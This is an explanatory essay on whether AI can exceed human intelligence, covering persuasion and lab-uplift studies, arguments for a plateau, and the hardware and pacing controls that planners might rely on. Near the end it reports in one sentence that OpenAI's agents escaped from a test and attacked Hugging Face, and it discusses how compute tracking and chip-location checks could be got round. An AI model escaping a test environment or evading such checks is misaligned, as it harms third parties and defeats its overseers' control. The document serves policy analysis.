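*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change in average agreement compared with that group.

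| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

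The AI's lead over the coached debaters came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups, people who heard more claims changed their views more. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and people were poor at telling them apart.

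The AI's advantage extended to a small but real financial decision in a separate experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The experiments also used strangers paid to take part in text conversations. Friends, doctors or experienced negotiators might do better than the people tested, and face-to-face conversation might reduce the AI's advantage in speed. The results show that people are not at the limit of this kind of persuasion, but give little indication of where that limit is.

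### Why a better forecaster may gain little

Even a perfect forecaster can't get a perfect score if the outcome depends partly on chance. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

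p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second part is the forecaster's error, and no amount of skill removes the first. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who always says 60% will average 0.22, and someone who knows the true chance will average 0.21. It would take more than 300 independent questions to distinguish the two reliably, so a close result in a tournament is poor evidence that the forecasters have similar ability.

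The limit on forecasting accuracy also depends on the information available. If an agent learns something that changes the chance of an event from 70% to 95%, the part of the expected forecast error that skill can't remove falls from 0.21 to under 0.05. A fair test of reasoning would give people and machines the same information, while a test of practical forecasting would let both search for more. Neither could forecast chaotic systems very far ahead. Comparing AI weather models with existing forecasts doesn't show how far AI exceeds people at prediction, because those forecasts already come from supercomputers.

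### AI help in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether knowledge from a screen leads to results in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

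Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't distinguish a substantial benefit from none. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. An analysis devised after the trial combined the tasks and suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

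The AI group also got further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better for showing what to do with one's hands.

Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helped beginners, not whether a machine could outperform a trained biologist. A beginner might follow excellent advice badly, or fail to ask the question that would have produced it. The models are also from mid-2025, and later ones might give better advice. The trial is good evidence that the models' strong results on written biology tests didn't lead to large gains for beginners in the lab that summer, but it can't show how well a robot with the same knowledge would do.

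### Where the headroom is known

Machines most clearly outperform people in tasks where a computer can check an attempt quickly. A chess program learns from millions of finished games, and a system that writes proofs can discard those that fail a check. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no comparable way to tell whether their research was good. This may explain why they did so much worse, although their tasks were also longer and more varied than a chess game.

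When people have already succeeded at a task, a machine's failure at it is little evidence about the limit on performance. The NeurIPS papers already contained better answers to their questions than the agents produced, so better answers were clearly possible. Showing that the limit is above human performance requires beating the best people. Machines have done this in chess, Go, text-based persuasion and some mathematical problems, but only the chess results also suggest how close machines are to the limit.

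Most of these comparisons are with individuals, but Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform large groups of experts. Solving mathematical problems that a whole field had failed to solve comes closest to that standard. Nobody has yet tested a machine against thousands of well-coordinated experts on a problem that takes years and has no known answer to check against.

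## Arguments that intelligence levels off near the human range

Without such a test, people who expect AI to level off near human ability have to argue from general principles. Some doubt that anything could be much smarter than a person. Others accept that a machine could be, but doubt that it would happen quickly.

### Does "smarter than human" mean anything?

Intelligence may not be a single quantity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond most people. If minds differ in hundreds of ways and each leads in some of them, "smarter than human" has no clear meaning. Kelly adds that no design can be best at everything, so a machine that does everything will do each task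 less well than a specialist. He expects machines to beat people at many tasks, but no single machine to beat them at every task.

A mind that is at least as good as another at everything, and better at something, is smarter by any standard. Otherwise, which mind is smarter depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose mind A scores 9 for memory and 2 for planning, while mind B scores 3 and 7. With equal weights, A leads 11 to 10, but if planning counts double, B leads 17 to 13.

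Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one set of weights in 2007. Their score adds up an agent's results in every world that a computer could simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

V is the reward the agent can expect in a given world, and 2^(−K) is the weight that AIXI gives that world at the start, so simple worlds count most. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues use this measure to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending above the human level. They accept that real systems will be stronger in some areas than in others, and that the programming language used to measure simplicity may affect the results in practice.

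Most purposes don't require a single score for intelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that the important skills are predicting and changing the world. A machine could be far better than humans at both and still be worse than a squirrel at finding acorns. Cars, lorries and tractors replaced most working horses, although none of them can do everything a horse does. A system can also contain many specialists and send each task to the best one, which avoids much of the trade-off between generality and specialised skill.

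Hoel's evidence for trade-offs includes savants, people with one extraordinary ability and severe difficulties elsewhere. But as the reply notes, mental abilities tend to be strong or weak together in most people. If human brains were at the point where improving one ability meant losing another, we would expect the opposite.

Kelly is right that no single number can show how far machines exceed people. A machine could be far ahead at most tasks and remain behind for years at an important one. Such unevenness makes the comparison harder to state, but doesn't limit how good a machine can become at any particular task.

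### No method is best on every problem

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

The proof is simple for a program that predicts strings of zeros and ones. Suppose it has seen ten digits. Of all the possible strings that begin with those ten, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so any prediction is correct for half of them. The same holds for every other digit, so every method averages 50% accuracy over all possible strings.

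Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He pointed out that the theorem counts every possible string equally, while the real world is full of patterns. Someone who believed all strings were equally likely would still give tails a 50% chance after seeing a coin land heads a thousand times in a row.

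His example of a more general method is Laplace's rule. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for instance, Laplace's rule gives tails a one in six chance. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, and does only slightly worse than always saying 50% if the coin is fair. If a forecaster loses log₂(1/p) bits after giving a probability of p to what happened, always saying 50% loses one bit per flip. Over 1,000 flips of a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses about 4 bits more than always saying 50%. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule loses about 154 bits less.

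People can also spot patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as alternating heads and tails, so they are more general predictors than the rule. The theorem allows this, and it also allows machines to be more general than people. It applies equally to all methods, so it gives no reason to think the human level is a maximum. It shows that any intelligence, human or artificial, relies on the world having patterns it can find.

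### Minds depend on their surroundings

Chollet also objected to treating intelligence as a "brain in a jar" that designers can improve without changing anything around it. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He added that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools. Human intelligence has not changed much, but people can now do far more than their ancestors could. *Limits to Learning* notes that crows, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes all evolved to roughly similar levels of intelligence, and questions whether humans went far beyond that level. It cites *The Secret of Our Success* by the anthropologist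 Joseph Henrich, which attributes human success to knowledge passed down and improved over generations. If this is right, much of the difference between people and other apes comes from culture, and a highly intelligent machine that had to start without inherited knowledge might achieve very little.

Machines can start by learning from what people have written, though sometimes they don't need to. MIRI's reply cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky adds that humanity also taught itself, since there was nobody else to teach it. As for the octopus, he expects that people could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a set of controls, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

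The comparison with Go is only partly convincing. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of simulated games. Civilisation's knowledge came from harvests, voyages and experiments, many of them slow. Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to expect machines to need time, instruments and feedback to get beyond what people know, but not to expect them to stop at that level.

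Chollet (2019) later developed a more precise view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. More recently, he has described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't a single unlimited quantity like height but rejects most of the rest of Chollet's view.

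Learning efficiency must have some upper limit, as AIXI shows, but nobody knows how close people are to it. A limit on efficiency also isn't a limit on total ability, as the comparison of birds with airliners showed. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still acquire far more skill if it had a thousand times as much experience.

### Energy and diminishing returns

Thinking takes energy, and an agent can get only a finite amount of it. If each gain in ability takes more energy than the last, ability will flatten out towards a fixed level.

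This argument depends on the limited supply of energy, because diminishing returns alone don't produce an asymptote. If ability rises by one point whenever computation grows tenfold, an agent with enough computation could still reach any level.

With a limited supply, a ceiling does exist, but the argument doesn't show where it is. Suppose that ability depends on power as follows:

ability = ceiling × power / (power + k).

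Ability approaches the ceiling without reaching it, and k is the power at which a mind is halfway there. If k is 20 watts, the human brain is already halfway, so no amount of extra power could more than double its ability. If k is 20 megawatts, the brain is about a millionth of the way to the ceiling. Thermodynamics allows either value, so someone would have to measure how ability rises with energy to show that the ceiling is near the human level.

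Some researchers argue from existing hardware that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on present computer designs because it would require too much energy, though they allow that designs copied from biology might solve the problem. This argument concerns engineering, and the brain already shows that human-level thought can run on about 20 watts.

*Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?*, a question posted on LessWrong, suggests that returns may fall steeply just above the human level. If a forecaster halves its errors at each step, its accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, and each gain is half the last. But the post also gives the sequence 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50%, in which accuracy doubles each time and the gains grow. Returns can therefore rise or fall depending on how good a system already is. People recognise familiar faces almost perfectly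 but predict stock prices poorly, so their position on the curve varies by task.

### When research gets harder

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that machines would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

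Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Transistor counts doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort rose 18-fold. He argues that the problems themselves get harder, so handing them to machines wouldn't help.

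The chip figures are less discouraging than they seem. In those 43 years transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times (log₂ 18). Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts. Davidson and Houlden call this ratio r when they apply it to software, and growth can accelerate when it is above 1. If the past pattern held and the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to the hardware they ran on, they could more than keep up with the growing difficulty of improving chips.

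That calculation assumes that more researchers are all that's needed, and Thorstad argues separately against this. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Chip research needs test chips and factories, which take time to build, and either could hold up the rest of the work.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computation brought at best linear progress. But linear progress need not slow down at the human level. Chess programs gained rating points steadily as they approached the best humans, and kept gaining after they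 passed them. Linear progress in Elo is also exponential progress in the odds of winning, as Ord's chess example showed.

Thorstad's criticism of the case for an explosion is stronger. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supports the model's central assumption with the steady growth of computing power, but this treats research effort as constant when it had grown enormously. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The population is now about 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

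None of this sets a limit near human ability. Thorstad says his arguments don't show that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, and that its supporters haven't yet given strong enough evidence for it. Machines could improve as slowly as he expects and still end up far more intelligent than people.

### Are people already universal?

A person with enough paper, pencils and time can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Some writers infer that people can understand any idea, because they can follow any explanation one step at a time. The physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" for this reason. Apes may never be able to learn algebra, but on this view humans have crossed a threshold and there isn't another one above it, so machines could be faster, have more memory and run as many copies without thinking in a fundamentally new way.

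The argument's weak point is that it assumes unlimited time. Kelly, who is also sceptical about superintelligence, stresses that computers are equivalent only if we ignore differences in speed and memory. If a mind uses 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thought. Following the steps also doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone could calculate a chess program's next move by hand without knowing why the move is good.

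Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, in MIRI's reply, helps show what the argument gets right. An engineer in 1517 who saw the design would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yet a good teacher could have explained that law in an afternoon. People may therefore be able to understand many discoveries they could not have made or foreseen. But nobody could finish reading an explanation a billion lines long, because at one line every ten seconds it would take more than 300 years.

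Even if humans are universal in this sense, machines could still be far more capable. A million copies of a mind with a person's kind of understanding, each working thousands of times faster, would outperform people at most work that depends on thinking. The argument concerns what kinds of thought are possible, so it doesn't limit how much a machine could achieve with them.

### What evolution suggests

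Humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence, so natural selection should have favoured more of it until more of it brought no further benefit. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* gives this as a reason to suspect that the human level is close to the point where further gains become very hard to achieve.

Natural selection, however, favours intelligence only as far as it helps to produce offspring. Brains stop growing larger when the extra benefit to survival and reproduction no longer outweighs the need for more food, the more dangerous births and the slower childhoods. A machine faces different trade-offs, so its best size may be very different. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that people evolved in groups, where being likeable and relying on someone else's intelligence can be more useful than working things out alone.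 Scientific American's account of the brain does suggest that neurons would soon meet physical limits if they evolved further, but those limits come from the way neurons work. MIRI's reply also points out that evolution never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small useful changes leads to them.

People who expect machines to go much further also argue from evolution. Bostrom holds that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Civilisation develops much faster than brains evolve, so if a species starts building a civilisation as soon as it is clever enough, it will have had almost no time to become cleverer.

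The timing fits less well than it first appears, because our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, with brains much the same size as before. People may have been clever enough to farm for most of that time but had to wait for a stable climate or enough accumulated knowledge. In that case, they could be well above the minimum intelligence needed.

A larger problem is that the argument concerns the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, not the maximum possible. If the maximum is only slightly above the minimum, humans could be both the least intelligent beings able to build a civilisation and close to the limit. The argument does remove one reason for thinking that humans are at the maximum, since evolution did not have to reach it before civilisation began.

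### The case against a plateau

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will stop improving around the human level, at least when many AI systems work together. They base this doubt mainly on the advantages of digital minds, such as copying and shared experience, and on the theoretical agent AIXI, which shows that much better learners are possible in principle. They expect the level AI reaches to depend on limits to effective compute or on diminishing returns from adding more.

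The advantages of copying hold even if individual systems stop improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software will cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and under $1,000 in ten. After ten years, an organisation could run a million systems for what one costs today. The researchers warn that demand for larger models, or for other uses of computing power, could make costs fall less.

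A million cheap AI systems may not be much more intelligent than one. They can divide up a search for software faults, but identical copies tend to overlook the same things, and many hard problems can't be split into parts. Genewein and colleagues leave open how well AI collectives would work together. The appeal to theory is also weaker than it looks, because no computer can run AIXI, and proving that a better learner exists in mathematics doesn't show that anyone can build one.

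Limits in training data could cause a plateau even if intelligence itself has no ceiling near the human range. Today's models learn largely from human writing, and there is no obvious reason why a system that only imitated people would surpass the best of them. High-quality text may also run out later this decade, and training on text written by present models can make later models worse. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can get past the limits of human data where a computer can score the results, and laboratories hope that simulations and real-world experience will do the same elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues think it equally possible that the present approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Such a stall might last for years but could still end if researchers found a better method.

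### Three separate disputes

Kelly argues that reason must be finite because nothing physical is known to be infinite, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Later he attacks "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He points out that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without an accelerator. He treats these points as one case against superhuman AI, but whether intelligence has a ceiling, whether that ceiling is near the human level, and whether machines would reach it quickly are separate questions.

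Almost everyone in this debate agrees that intelligence has a ceiling, since energy, matter and time are limited. How close humans are to it depends on the task, and general principles can't settle the question. People have reached the ceiling in tic-tac-toe but are well below it in chess. For most work, such as running a company or finding a new drug, nobody knows how close they are.

The speed of progress is also separate from the height of the ceiling. If ability could be measured on a simple scale, machines that started at the human level and doubled in ability every year would reach a ceiling of ten times that level in a little over three years. If the ceiling were a million times the human level and machines doubled in ability only once a decade, they would take about 200 years to reach it, but they would pass ten times the human level after about 33 years.

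## What the limits mean for planning around advanced AI

Governments, hospitals and banks have to prepare for advanced AI before anyone knows how far it can exceed human ability. A plan that relies on a physical limit can fail even if the limit is real, because AI may become dangerous long before reaching it.

### Questions to ask about a limit

A planner who hears that something will hold AI back can ask:

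- **Would AI meet the limit before it gained the capability that matters?** The speed of light delays every message sent across the world, but not by enough to stop a theft from a bank.
- **Does the limit hold AI back more than people?** Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year. That rules out a machine with perfect foresight, but not one that beats people at everything else.
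- **How long will the limit last?** A law of nature is permanent, while a shortage of chips lasts until somebody builds more factories.

| Assumption | Does it bind in time? | More than people? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will run out of power" | It may slow growth, but a human brain needs only 20 watts | Yes, at present, especially in learning | Until supply or efficiency improves |
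| "It will run out of data" | Perhaps, for systems that mainly imitate text | Yes, since people learn from far less | Until someone finds better methods |
| "It cannot predict people" | No, for most fraud and persuasion | No | Permanently, for exact long-range prediction of chaotic behaviour |
| "It must wait for experiments" | Yes for new drugs, usually not for software | No, and AI can run more at once | Weeks to years for each round |
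| "It cannot break strong encryption" | Yes, if the only way in is to try every 256-bit key | No | Permanently for that method, unknown for shortcuts |

The limits constrain some capabilities more than others. Waiting for experiments would slow an AI developing a new material, because someone has to make and test each sample. It would hardly slow one looking for faults in a bank's software, because the AI could run a copy of the program and try thousands of attacks an hour.

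### Protection against any attacker, however intelligent

Some assurances don't depend on how clever the attacker is. The best example is the one-time pad, a form of encryption. The sender adds a secret random number from 0 to 25 to each letter of the message, going back to A after Z, and the receiver subtracts the same numbers. An eavesdropper who intercepts the letters XQK can find a key that turns them into YES, but can also find one for every other three-letter word. All the keys are equally likely, so the intercepted letters reveal only the length of the message, however much thought or computing power the eavesdropper applies.

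This proof assumes that the key is random, secret, as long as the message and used only once. In the early 1940s, the Soviet Union printed some of its pads in duplicate. American codebreakers noticed the repetition and eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages, even though the proof was correct.

Most modern encryption uses short keys. Trying every 256-bit key would take far too much energy, but an attacker might find a shortcut. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic reported an algorithm that in theory solves some of the problems behind two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM for setting up secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that the algorithm was found with unreleased Claude models and beats older methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still considers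 both standards among the strongest available, but now has less long-term confidence in the family of mathematical problems they share.

The attack also needs a quantum computer, and Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that reviewers consider current data safe. The attack matters more for information that must stay secret for decades, because an attacker can copy encrypted files now and wait for a way to read them. An organisation with such files should be able to switch encryption schemes quickly.

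Even a perfect encryption scheme protects a message only while it is encrypted. A doctor has to decrypt a patient's record to read it, and a malicious program on the doctor's computer can then copy the screen. An attacker might also persuade a clerk to hand over a password, and AI is already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. In UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in US crypto standards*, Ben Madi of the security company Tenable says that AI can already help find software bugs that attackers can exploit. The article also mentions a Reuters survey of 16 companies, some of which reported 30–100% more breaches in October than in earlier periods. The survey is small and doesn't show that AI caused the increase, but it shows where attackers succeed without breaking the encryption.

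### Shortages that only buy time

Shortages of data, electricity and money give much weaker protection. *But won't we run out of data*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that these shortages can only delay AI. People learn from much less data than present models, and a human body runs on about 100 watts, so a shortage of data or electricity can't rule out human-level intelligence.

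It also gives two rates of improvement. Leading AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and one estimate found that the computation needed for a given result halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together they give

1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 4.

If both rates continued, effective compute could grow about fourfold a year with no new power stations. That is optimistic, because owners would have to replace their old chips and some of the software gains appear only in very large training runs. Even so, AI ability could keep rising on a fixed supply of power.

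The existence of the brain doesn't show how long a shortage would delay AI. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but engineers have been trying to build a commercial fusion power plant since the 1950s. A shortage could delay AI for decades or only a few months, and a planner who relies on it has to estimate which.

The value of a delay depends on what people do during it. If a country needs ten years to replace the vulnerable control systems in its power grid, a two-year shortage of chips will not protect the grid unless the work is already well under way.

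### Chips, electricity and buildings

Shortages of physical inputs also give governments something to observe and control. Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in three months. That is the size Davidson and Houlden assumed for the first AI that could do all the research at an AI company. A 100-megawatt Rubin data centre performs at most 7 × 10^20 operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. The developer would need about 4.5 such sites, with 180,000 processors and 450 megawatts of power in total. The developer could not hide that power demand from the electricity company, and satellites could see the buildings and their heat.

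The chips are also hard to make in secret. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI, and supports the American limits on selling them to China.

Money and local politics already slow data-centre construction. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres. The largest cloud companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds that year, and investors charged a premium of about 1.15 percentage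 points on AI-linked debt, compared with 0.78 for similarly safe borrowers. These pressures make growth more expensive, but they affect all AI computing, including harmless uses, and may push data centres to countries with less opposition.

The speed of light can help inspectors check where a chip is. If a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so whatever replied is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. No amount of intelligence can make the signal travel faster. But somebody who extracted the chip's secret identification key could send the reply from another computer near the server, so the inspectors would still have to trust the hardware that stores the key.

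In May 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested tracking computation and energy use for oversight, and limiting how much the most capable systems could improve each year. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues called for faster development of verification technology, so that rivals who don't trust each other could check whether both sides were keeping an agreement.

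### How better software weakens control of hardware

Counting chips becomes a less useful way to track AI development as each chip does more. If software alone improved threefold a year, the training run that needed 180,000 processors would need fewer than 7,000 after three years and about 740 after five. Its power use would fall over those five years from 450 megawatts to less than 2, a level common among factories. Better chips would reduce both figures further. Even without moving beyond CMOS, chips at that technology's limits could in principle do the work of a 100-megawatt site with about 0.6 megawatts. AI development is therefore visible because present technology is inefficient, and no law of physics requires it to remain so.

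The most capable systems at any given time would probably still need very large sites, because their developers would use better software too. Controlling hardware is therefore more useful for identifying who is about to develop a dangerous capability than for stopping others from developing it several years later.

A limit on computation also slows progress less than it first appears to. If governments froze the total amount of hardware but software kept improving threefold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute would take about two years instead of one to grow tenfold. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a freeze might slow software progress as well, though nobody knows by how much.

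The same arithmetic makes a unilateral limit less costly. At tenfold growth a year, a company that gave up half its computation would fall behind by

log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 years,

or less than four months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about the American lead over China, which it puts at six or seven months. It estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely, for example by learning from the output of American models. They might therefore slow down too if American companies did. The article concludes that limits on computation would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. A limit that kept tightening would cost more each year, and the estimate of how much China gains by following is uncertain.

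**Measuring ability directly.** In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed standards that would apply when a model passed a certain level of ability, and suggested perplexity as the most promising measure, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text:

perplexity = 2^(bits per token).

The larger Pythia model, at 2.98 bits per token, has a perplexity of about 7.9, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The smaller one, at 3.44 bits, has a perplexity of 10.9. Perplexity reflects gains from both hardware and software, so developers can't use better algorithms to get around a perplexity limit as they can with a limit on FLOP. But perplexity depends on the test text, and predicting text well is a different skill from planning an attack. Training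 a model to carry out tasks can even make it worse at predicting ordinary text while making it more capable.

Anthropic's approach is to slow the process by which AI helps to build better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits on this process as one of five principles for new laws. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and safety standards that rise with a model's ability. Under the proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Regulators could extend the wait.

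If each generation of models has to help build the next, making each new model wait 60 to 90 days before it can do so allows at most four to six generations a year, even if AI does all the research instantly. Anthropic is testing a wait of 14 days, which would allow at most 26. Greater intelligence could not shorten either wait, just as it cannot shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time. But an older model could keep doing research during the wait, and a company might divide one large improvement into many small ones that the rule doesn't cover.

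### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat advanced AI as all-powerful. A security team that believes no defence can stop a superintelligence may not bother to fix known faults that also let in ordinary criminals. A government might accept a reckless programme because it thinks the first country to build a superintelligence will control everything for ever. People could also waste money by assuming that AI will soon solve a problem. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to restore the climate. Cancelling other climate work would therefore be a gamble.

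The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will stop improving near human level. A company that assumes this might rely on its staff to check AI work that has become too complicated for them to understand. A regulator might wait until a dangerous system appears before writing safety rules, and then find that testing the system takes longer than copying it.

Even if that assumption were right, planners could still be badly unprepared. At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute would increase ten-billion-fold in a decade. Someone who can run one AI system today could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Prices for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year, though competition between sellers caused some of that fall. A fraudster who can afford a million assistants of ordinary ability poses a very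 different threat from one who can afford only one.

The costs of the two mistakes are not equal in every case. Keeping spare paper records in a hospital is cheap even if AI never threatens its computers, while going without them could be disastrous. Cancelling a useful medical AI is expensive if the feared danger is tiny. If p is the chance that a danger arises, L the part of the loss a precaution would prevent, and C the precaution's cost, it is worth taking when

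p × L > C.

A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1%. Uncertainty about AI is therefore not in itself a reason to wait. But this calculation includes only the losses that the precaution would prevent, and for most AI policies nobody knows that amount well.

### The 2026 debate about slowing down

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate as AI speeds up AI research. This uncertainty creates what the report calls an evidence dilemma. Early rules may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. The report does not recommend which policy governments should choose.

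In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools that could control the pace of automated AI development if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement did not call for a pause. The signatories disagreed about using such tools. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate slowing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

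Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, arguing that companies should already be slowing down. He was responding partly to faster progress since the summer and partly to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

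Some of the companies' promises have already delayed their work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this significantly hurt its competitive position. OpenAI also wants to limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become. The limit would be well below any physical one and could rise as safety methods improve.

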